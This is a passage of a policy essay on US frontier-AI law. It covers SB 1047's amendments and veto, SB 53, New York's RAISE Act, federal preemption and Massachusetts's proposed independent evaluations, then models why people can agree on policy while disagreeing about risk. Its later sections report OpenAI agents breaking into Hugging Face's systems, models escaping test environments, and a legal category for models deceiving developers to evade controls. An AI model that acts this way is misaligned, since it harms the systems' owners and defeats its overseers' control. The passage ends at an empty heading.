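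(4 × 10^25) ÷ (2 × 10^26) = 20%

so Alder remains responsible. Later that month, the Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Birch is above it and becomes a developer with duties of its own. The final text adds the $10 million test, which Birch also meets, so it has to write a safety plan, hire an auditor and be able to shut down the copies it controls.

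If Birch uses only 10^24 operations, for about $700,000, it has no duties as a developer under the final text. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, which supports the bill, reads the text as leaving Alder responsible for the result. That was probably the intention, but the definition of a derivative is badly worded. It includes copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of *more* than $10 million, so a copy fine-tuned for less is not clearly included. A court could still hold Alder responsible if the original model had materially enabled the harm.

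Most fine-tuning is closer to this small-scale version, and even a little can change a model substantially. The Assembly committee compared the 13 trillion tokens that OpenAI had reportedly used to train GPT-4 with the roughly 200,000 that, by OpenAI's account, are enough to start changing a model's behaviour, a ratio of 65 million to one. The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety against all the fine-tuning below the threshold, and hoped that regulators would adjust the threshold as they learned more.

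The $10 million test would have made little difference at first, because reaching the compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations already cost about $21 million at the same 2024 prices. It would have protected fine-tuners later, because from 2027 a state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amount. Calvin adds that a company would have counted only its own fine-tuning, so Birch would not have had to find out how much fine-tuning Alder did before publishing the model.

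### Who changed position

On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original". Anthropic (2024) judged in the letter that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. The company had promised stronger support if it got every change it requested, but the legislature kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days, and the requirement that cloud providers identify large customers.

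Anthropic came to think better of the bill because of the amendments. Its view of the danger had stayed the same. In July it thought AI would very likely become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and in August it thought serious misuse was possible within one to three years. It also criticised the bill's supporters for waiting until very late to deal with burdens that did nothing for safety.

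OpenAI wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that only federal rules would keep America ahead of China. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". Kwon's objection applied to any state law of this kind, so no amendment could have answered it. Anthropic also thought that in theory the federal government might be best placed to handle these risks, but it doubted that Congress would act in time.

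The later changes addressed several objections that Andreessen Horowitz had raised in writing on 2 August. They removed the perjury penalty, the "reasonable assurance" standard and the Frontier Model Division. The final text also exempted safety plans and audit reports from public-records requests, which the firm had feared competitors would use.

Some of its other complaints were mistaken. The threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations applied to fine-tuning models that were already covered, but the firm warned that three existing models, among them Llama 3.1 405B, already exceeded it because of the computation used in their original training. To show that start-ups would pass the $100 million mark, it cited companies that had raised that much from investors, but the mark applied to spending on one model.

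The firm stayed opposed, and its broadest objections applied to the final text as much as to earlier versions. It argued that the bill interfered with commerce between states, that the law already punished people who made weapons or attacked computers, and that government should regulate products when they reach consumers rather than during development.

Before the August changes, Meta had complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. While Newsom was considering the bill, the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM had founded to promote open AI, said that its concerns from May remained. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also remained opposed, partly because it thought the bill would make it harder for small companies to compete by using open models.

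The best-known researchers did not change sides as the bill was amended. In April, Hinton called it "very sensible" and said the danger from AI required legislation "with real teeth", while Bengio called the bill practical. By July, Fortune (2024) listed both among the bill's supporters, and Ng, LeCun and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li among its critics. Li argued in Fortune on 6 August that the bill would harm open-source development and academic research, and Bengio defended it there later that month. Hinton continued to support the bill after amendments weakened it. Ng and LeCun continued to oppose it, and Ng mainly argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have had to comply, endorsed the bill on 26 August, though he described the decision as a tough call.

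Democrats in Congress disagreed with Democrats in Sacramento about the bill. In a 19 August letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members of Congress credited the amendments with adding flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". The state senate had passed a stricter version by 32 votes to 1 in the spring. It approved the final version by 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia's article on the bill. The bill had become milder, but its opponents had had three more months to organise.

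### What open-source developers and large companies gained

Open-source developers gained the limit on shutdowns, the protection for small fine-tuning runs and a seat on the new board. They also gained a plan to place CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, in the University of California, where academic researchers could use it. The other main August concessions helped any company that could afford to train a covered model. The reasonable care standard, the end of the perjury penalty and the limits on fines helped OpenAI as much as Meta. Start-ups that trained their own models benefited most from the $100 million threshold.

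Open-source developers most needed freedom from responsibility for what strangers do with a published model, and they did not get it. In August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they supported the bill's aims but that it needed changes to avoid harming the open-source community. According to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, critics feared that liability would discourage companies like Meta from publishing weights, which would hurt start-ups that could not afford to train their own models.

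The August text narrowed that liability by requiring that the original model had "materially enabled" the harm. If an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the developer would not be liable. The amendments also limited the exception for public information to what an ordinary person could access, so it would not cover a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon.

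Wiener could give up the perjury penalty or the new division because neither was essential to preventing a catastrophe. Developers' liability for downstream misuse was harder to give up. A terrorist who wanted help from an open model would probably fine-tune it cheaply, and a bill that excused the original developer in that case would have left out one of the main dangers it was written to prevent. People who thought the danger was imaginary had no reason to accept that liability in any form. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had told the Senate committee in April that the bill forced developers to guard against nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality".

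## From the SB 1047 veto to disclosure laws and the fight over preemption

Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, but he did not share the Chamber of Progress's view that the dangers had no basis in reality. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he disagreed with people who saw no problem and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted developers to adopt safety protocols and bad actors to face severe consequences, and he thought California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

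### What Newsom rejected

Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and computation. He thought this might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where people used a model and what data it handled, so strict standards would apply to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Together, the complaints imply that the bill covered both too little and too much. Regulating uses, as IBM and Andrew Ng favoured, would deal with both complaints but do little about terrorists, one of the main threats the bill addressed.

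Newsom also wanted regulation to follow evidence about how AI's abilities were developing. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days. He did not say how much evidence would justify a law to prevent a catastrophe, but it had to be less than proof, since he had ruled out waiting for a catastrophe to happen.

### The expert report and SB 53

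Newsom asked a group of experts for another approach, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that, under this approach, companies design their own precautions because they know most about their models. They publish the evidence for those precautions, and public bodies get ways to check. Disclosure partly answers Newsom's complaint because it produces the evidence legislators need before deciding on anything stricter. According to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025), the experts wanted to keep SB 1047's whistleblower protections but did not mention its shutdown requirement.

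Scott Wiener based a new bill on the report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the vetoed bill. In the new law, the threshold mainly determines who has to publish documents. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

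The table compares the duties of large developers. Under SB 53, developers with $500 million or less in annual revenue only have to publish a short report on each new model, report serious incidents and respect whistleblowers' rights.

| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish and follow a plan, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish and follow a plan of the company's own design | Much as in SB 53 |
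| Testing | Assess each model before release, with a yearly outside audit | Publish summaries of risk assessments and of any outsiders' role; no audit | Much as in SB 53 |
| Stopping a model | Be able to shut it down; no release at unreasonable risk | No duty | No duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents | No new protection |
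| Liability for harm | The state can sue for damages | Nothing beyond existing law | Nothing beyond existing law |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 is close to what Anthropic had proposed in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. Anthropic wanted to let companies write their own safety plans but hold them liable if the plans were poor. SB 53 leaves out that liability, so a company can comply by writing an undemanding plan and following it.

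SB 53 is stricter than the vetoed bill in one respect, because the attorney general can seek a fine before anyone is harmed. But the fine is small. Anthropic's revenue had reportedly reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

SB 53 also gives open-weight developers the freedom that SB 1047 would have denied them. Alder, the invented company that published a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, would have to report on the model but would have no special liability for what others did with it. Birch, which fine-tuned the model with 4 × 10^25 operations, would probably have no duties.

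New York reached almost the same result by cutting back a stronger bill. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would replace much of the text with language based on SB 53. The amended act drops the ban on release and cuts the fines, but keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

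### Who accepted disclosure, and what they accepted

Anthropic went from cautious approval of SB 1047 to open support for SB 53, which mostly required what the company already did. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written two days before the legislature's session ended, shows that Wiener had dropped independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million and removed protection for contractors to meet other groups' objections. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce still wanted further changes.

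Some free-market advocates accepted SB 53 because it did so little. The law requires large developers to explain how they would deal with a model that escapes their control, but it does not tell them which precautions to take. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises it for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". That description is not quite right, because a model escaping control was still hypothetical for most legislators in 2025. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, makes a better case by calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

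Safety groups accepted SB 53 as a first step. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that in February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex a "high" cybersecurity risk and then released it without the safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The allegation shows how enforcing companies' own promises gives them a reason to promise less or more vaguely.

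The public cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported, because reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services are exempt from public-records requests and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Large developers also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries matter most to people who fear a loss of control before release, but they are also confidential.

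OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a larger gap. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or injury, and a third involves harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines much as the FRONTIER Act does. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Late amendments had limited some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm. Nobody died at Hugging Face, so OpenAI probably had to report the attack only if it fitted the fourth description.

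California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, Mission Local reported. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times. Nathan Calvin, by then at the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have required audits and further measures against such incidents. He is right about the audits, which would have started in 2026. But the bill's ban on using unreasonably risky models inside a company exempted evaluations, and this attack happened during one.

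After the attack, OpenAI and Newsom both sought further AI safety measures. In August OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Newsom issued an order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He also signed two laws that prepare for outside checks, one on organisations that verify the safety of AI systems and another on a register of AI auditors.

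The recommendations that followed on 18 November go beyond SB 1047 in some ways. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing from training onwards. It would also be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, a power SB 1047 did not include, and could cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments, so he could argue that he now had the evidence he had asked for in 2024. He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would have to carry out most of the plan.

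### Three attempts to override the states

While California was writing SB 53, Republicans in Washington were trying to stop states from regulating AI. Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. While Congress was still considering the clause, California's experts published their report, which argued that well-made state rules could suit local needs and still leave room for federal action, GovTech reported.

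On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Most of the opposition had little to do with extinction. The ban would have covered laws on deepfakes, children's safety and automated hiring. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the vote to remove it, represented Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The clause also offered no federal rules to replace the state laws, so even senators who wanted a single national standard could vote against it.

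Trump tried again with an executive order on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order worked indirectly. In it, Trump created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. He also called for a bill that would override state laws. Unless Congress passed one, the task force would have to rely on weaker arguments, such as that a state law interferes too much with commerce between states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month.

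In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It offered the states' defenders more than the 2025 clause had. Preemption would last three years instead of ten, and federal law would require developers to publish reports and large developers to pay for outside audits. The time limit would put pressure on Congress, since states could regulate again unless it agreed on an extension. But three years is a long time in AI, and a state that discovered a new danger in the first year would have to persuade Congress to act.

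Most participants said they would prefer federal rules. Barry Finegold, the state senator behind a Massachusetts proposal stricter than SB 53, called AI regulation a federal priority but thought states should step in (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). Anthropic had taken much the same view when it supported SB 53. SB 53 itself keeps rules uniform within California by stopping cities and counties from passing their own on catastrophic AI risk. It also lets a developer report incidents under an equivalent federal rule, if the state approves one.

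The dispute is therefore mainly about what should apply until Congress acts, and whether states may go further once it has. A company that expects weak federal rules has a reason to want preemption, whatever it thinks of the danger. So does a company that would accept strict rules but does not want to follow several versions of them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among the states on publishing safety frameworks, which weakens the second company's complaint as long as the states keep copying one another.

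### Massachusetts and the independent evaluators

The Massachusetts Senate moved to depart from other states' AI laws on 24 July 2026, when it added Finegold's AI rules to a $575 million economic development bill, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). Leading developers would have to let independent evaluators assess the catastrophic risks of their models at least every 120 days and make the findings public. The state could not use the findings to halt development.

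*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that OpenAI preferred the law Illinois had just adopted. Illinois requires a yearly outside audit, mainly of whether a company follows its own safety guidelines and makes the required disclosures. Massachusetts would require a similar audit, but its evaluators would also judge how dangerous the models are, whatever the company's guidelines say. A developer that promised to test only for biological weapons, and did so, could pass the Illinois audit and still get a damning report in Massachusetts.

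Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. The reviews would not necessarily cause delays, since they would recur on a schedule and the state could not use them to block anything. But they would take up staff time, and a company might hesitate to release a model while evaluators were preparing a bad report on it. Google also disagreed with Anthropic over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

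Altman and Amodei had both signed the extinction statement, and by August 2026 both their companies supported some regulation of frontier models. They disagreed about whether an outsider should check a company's honesty or its judgement, and about whether one state should move ahead of the others. OpenAI had held the same position on the second question since its letter against SB 1047.

### After the midterm elections

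By early December 2026, Congress had neither preempted state AI laws nor passed federal rules for frontier models, and pending bills were due to lapse in January. Democrats will then control both houses, so Republicans will need their votes to pass preemption. Trahan's draft suggests that some Democrats would accept temporary preemption in exchange for federal requirements, but any such bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. For now, the states remain the main source of binding American rules on catastrophic AI risk.

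New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Massachusetts, the House passed the economic development bill 148 to 2 without any AI rules. Negotiators from the two chambers had been trying to agree on a common text since 30 July, and Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that they had not done so as of 3 December. The bill will fail unless both chambers pass a final version by 5 January.

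## Whether agreeing on a policy requires agreeing on the risk

Anthropic and some free-market writers who find its fears speculative both accepted SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic split over SB 1047, although their chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had both signed the extinction statement. Agreeing on the danger is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for agreeing on a law. Simple arithmetic helps show when people will agree on one but not the other.

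### Weighing a measure

Suppose a person supports a measure if

b + p·e·L > c

Here b is the measure's ordinary benefit, such as less fraud or better information for customers, and c is its cost. The measure's value as insurance is p·e·L, where p is the probability of a catastrophe without the measure, e is the share of that risk the measure would remove, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happened.

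Ruth puts p at 10% and Omar puts it at 0.01%. They agree on everything else, including a loss of 10,000 units, where one unit could be $1 billion. The table shows each person's value of b + p·e·L, which they compare with c.

| Measure | b | e | c | Ruth's total | Omar's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 2 | 0.01 | 1 | 12 | 2.01 |
| Licence | 5 | 0.2 | 50 | 205 | 5.2 |
| Licence that concentrates power | 5 | −0.05 | 50 | −45 | 4.95 |

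Ruth and Omar both support the reporting duty. Omar would support it even if he put the risk, p, at zero, because its ordinary benefit exceeds its cost, which makes it a no-regret measure. They disagree about the licence because almost all of its value to Ruth is insurance against that risk, which is worth only 0.2 to Omar.

The licence passes for anyone who puts the risk above

(50 − 5) ÷ (0.2 × 10,000) = 2.25%

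If people support a measure when they think the risk is above, say, 2%, someone who puts it at 3% would vote with someone at 90% and against someone at 1%. For any one measure, the distance between two estimates matters less than whether they fall on the same side of that threshold.

If Jeremy Howard's argument persuades Ruth that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and officials, and that this would raise the risk of catastrophe by a twentieth, she still puts p at 10%, but e becomes −0.05 and her total falls to −45. She then opposes the licence more strongly than Omar does, because she takes the danger more seriously. She would also have changed sides if she had concluded only that the licence removed less than 4.5% of the risk.

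An argument that seems to be about "the risk" may therefore be about something else. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts disagreements into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Ruth and Omar's dispute over p is mostly factual and causal, while how bad extinction would be is largely a moral question.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The figure for L is the hardest to defend. At $1 billion a unit, L's 10,000 units equal less than half a year's output of the American economy, which is far too little for the end of humanity. Valuing the lives lost in extinction at $10 million each would raise L to 80 million units. Omar's insurance would then be worth 1,600 units, and he should support the licence after all. If he also counts future generations, L becomes so large that almost any probability above zero justifies almost any cost.

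Many people reasonably refuse to follow the calculation that far, because evidence cannot reliably establish such small probabilities. But a huge L also magnifies any harm the measure does, so if the licence raised the risk even slightly, Ruth and Omar should both reject it. With a loss that large, the decision depends mainly on whether the measure raises or lowers the risk, which depends on how governments and companies behave.

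The test also leaves out how passing one measure changes the chance of passing another. Omar gains about 1 from the reporting duty and would lose about 45 from the licence. If he thinks passing the duty makes the licence three percentage points more likely, he should oppose the duty. Ruth gains 11 from the duty and 155 from the licence, so she should oppose the duty if she thinks it makes the licence eight points less likely. Both can sensibly oppose a measure they consider good in itself, which may be one reason why disclosure rules that cost little to follow have had determined opponents.

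Finally, the test adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, find that researchers who study present harms and researchers who worry about losing control of AI differ in their values as well as in the probability they give to catastrophe. The first group tends to prioritize people who already carry most of the burdens, while the second tends to prioritize protecting the greatest number of people, including those not yet born. Two people with the same p could therefore disagree about a law that slightly reduced a danger to everyone but did nothing about discriminatory hiring software.

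### Agreeing without the reasons

Ruth and Omar's agreement on reporting is an example of what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". People settle on a result and a modest reason for it, and leave the deeper reasons open. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species even if some think people have obligations to nature, some think those species keep ecosystems stable, and some think an obscure species might provide a medicine. Sunstein writes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

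Sunstein was mainly describing judges, who must decide many cases quickly alongside colleagues with different philosophies. But he opened with a remark by Stephen Breyer, who said the commission that wrote America's federal sentencing guidelines had relied on past practice because there were good arguments in opposite directions about how much punishment each crime deserved. Lawmakers did something similar with AI when they copied the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order.

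People can also agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires. Sunstein notes that nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. Legislators have often created regulators by requiring rules to be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to work out what that means. The extinction statement was an agreement on a principle. The FRONTIER Act's requirement that risks be "acceptable" would work similarly, whereas SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents leaves little to interpret.

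Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement to AI policy two years before the extinction statement. They wanted researchers who studied near-term problems, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate with those who studied long-term dangers. They argued that such an agreement makes sense when people share an urgent practical problem and are unlikely to resolve their disagreement soon. One of their examples is a limit on opaque systems that steer what people see and believe. Some people would support it to protect privacy and political freedom now, and others because they fear that one generation could use such tools to impose its values on all later ones.

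They also argue that experts have more influence when they are united. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003 and arguably lost a chance to shape policy on their field. These cases make the argument plausible, though they are too few to establish a rule.

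Stix and Maas hoped to bridge a narrower gap than the one between Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz. Both of their groups wanted public policy to make AI more responsible, so both would rate the ordinary benefit of many measures as high. A sceptic who thinks existing law already deals with fraud and discrimination would see little ordinary benefit in the same measures, and so would have much less to agree on with Ruth.

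Stix and Maas acknowledge that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent and that others might contest this, as many sceptics do. The case for setting aside the disagreement about risk therefore depends partly on a view of the risk.

### When a hard case arrives

People who have never discussed their reasons for supporting a policy don't know where their agreement ends, and Stix and Maas warn that it may break down suddenly. Suppose a developer reports, as required, that its new model gave a novice useful help with a pathogen in some tests but not in others. Ruth wants the government to stop the release. Omar replies that the results are inconclusive and that he only ever agreed to reporting. Both have kept to the agreement, but it doesn't settle whether the government should stop the release.

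California faced a similar difficulty after the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's duty to report it under SB 53 probably depended on whether it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to escape human control could easily think it did, while someone who finds that scenario fanciful might see a serious but ordinary computer crime. Legislators had passed the law without agreeing on how dangerous AI is and left that question to whoever had to apply it.

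The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted deeper justifications than Sunstein's agreements provide. Dorf (2013), in *Dworkin, Determinacy and the War on Terror*, grants that such agreements have limits but thinks this criticism often misses Sunstein's point that people frequently can't agree on anything deeper. If they are no more likely to agree on the deep question than on the practical one, telling them that the deep question underlies the practical one does little good. Dorf would rather ask which institutions should decide, and by what procedure.

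That reply is useful for AI policy. Ruth and Omar could agree in advance to the FRONTIER Act's proposal that an official may delay a release for 45 days but must justify the delay if the developer challenges it. They could then settle the pathogen case without first agreeing on p. Their estimates of p would still matter, because each would want an official who shared their estimate, and a rule about who has to prove what usually favours one side.

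Stix and Maas think the worst result would be agreement on a vague phrase such as "responsible AI development", which could discourage people from arguing about principles while committing no one to action. Dorf discusses a similar argument about American history, that people have sincerely professed liberty and equality while supporting practices that now look incompatible with both.

### Eight weeks of argument about the risk

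Agreement on p would reduce many of these difficulties, and the Forecasting Research Institute tested how far argument could produce it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and debating online and by video. Nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting events, and the other two were experts in the field. The 11 worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by members of the effective altruism movement.

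The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years counted as an existential catastrophe, so the estimates excluded a future in which billions of people lived comfortably but had permanently lost power to machines.

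Misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species, including humans, have often driven others extinct.

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was partly because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention after the release of GPT-4. Their estimates therefore already included a forecast about policy, which is a problem for the test above because p should be the probability without the measure. If a government did nothing because these estimates had fallen, it would remove one of the reasons they fell.

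Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR, or a similar group that tests AI for dangerous abilities, about whether AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

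Even so, a small change in belief can change a vote. To show how much people might learn from a good question, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1%, and who would raise that estimate to 3.37% if a certain event happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. With the figures in the table, people support the licence if they put the risk above 2.25%, so the event would turn the sceptic from an opponent into a supporter. A worried person at 25% would still think the danger seven times as likely as the sceptic does, but both would support the licence.

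Some sceptics already thought their own estimates were high enough to act on. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. This view implies a very large L. At L = 10,000, someone who puts the risk at 1% would reject the licence in the table, but at L = 100,000 their total would be 205 and the licence would pass easily. The study was about forecasts, so we can't tell how many other sceptics would have voted this way.

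The groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who expects that change to take four more centuries has good reason to put off costly rules, even if she thinks the danger is real.

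According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up to an earlier tournament by the institute found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated near-term AI progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI then achieved. This may not have changed many minds about extinction, because progress in many AI abilities was not a strong crux for either group in 2023. Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour mattered more to the sceptics. OpenAI's agents provided one in July 2026 when they broke into a company's systems, although that is not the same as surviving independently and resisting shutdown.

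### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay "AI as Normal Technology" the same month. In July, Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

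The two sides then wrote a joint text with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in November, lists 11 points of agreement. The policy points include openness about safety measures, independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. These are more specific than anything in the extinction statement, but the list does not mention licences, pauses or limits on publishing weights.

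Some of the text's agreement on policy rests on a shared forecast, so it does not prove that people can agree on policy while disagreeing completely about the risk. Its authors agreed about much of the near future. According to the text, published in Asterisk, they all expected that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, would probably not arrive before 2029. They also agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that its arrival within the next decade would not be normal at all.

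They differ on what happens after that. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033. They expect methods of controlling weaker systems to fail as AI becomes more superhuman, so they think it extremely important that such a system's goals match people's goals. Kapoor and Narayanan put more trust in other forms of control, and expect the need for real-world experience to limit how fast AI improves. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they have discussed why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

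The situation most likely to strain this agreement therefore has an approximate date, but part of it may come early. The authors expected that, before strong AGI, AI would work mostly as a tool and would not operate autonomously for long periods. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People with either pair of beliefs could support a rule requiring OpenAI to report the attack, but deciding whether to halt research on such agents would test their agreement.

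### Similar beliefs about danger, different policies

People rarely publish both a probability of catastrophe and a verdict on a specific bill, so exact comparisons are hard to find. The clearest may be between Anthropic's positions before and after the August amendments to SB 1047, which changed the company's verdict on the bill but not its view of the danger.

Among the sceptics, Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun both doubt that language models will lead to general intelligence, but Marcus wanted a new agency for AI, while LeCun opposed rules on research and development.

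Bristow and colleagues describe researchers who agree on policy without agreeing on the danger. Those who study present harms generally consider out-of-control AI a negligible danger for the foreseeable future, but they support many of the same policy proposals as those who fear it. For them, as for Marcus, the ordinary benefits of regulation can outweigh its drawbacks even if p is zero. LeCun accepts that reasoning for driver assistance and similar products. He would move closer to Marcus on the rest only if someone persuaded him that today's models do more harm than he thinks, or that engineers and existing laws are worse at preventing it.

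## Measures that both sides could support

A no-regret measure has to be worth adopting even if AI poses no risk of extinction. Gary Marcus's reasons for regulating AI pass this test because they do not depend on that risk. A sceptic can still value preventing smaller disasters, such as an AI-assisted epidemic that kills 100,000 people or a cyberattack that closes a country's hospitals for a week. But the hope that a measure will lead to stronger rules later does not count as a benefit, because someone who puts the risk of extinction at zero may not want those rules.

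### What the evidence-based policy papers ask for

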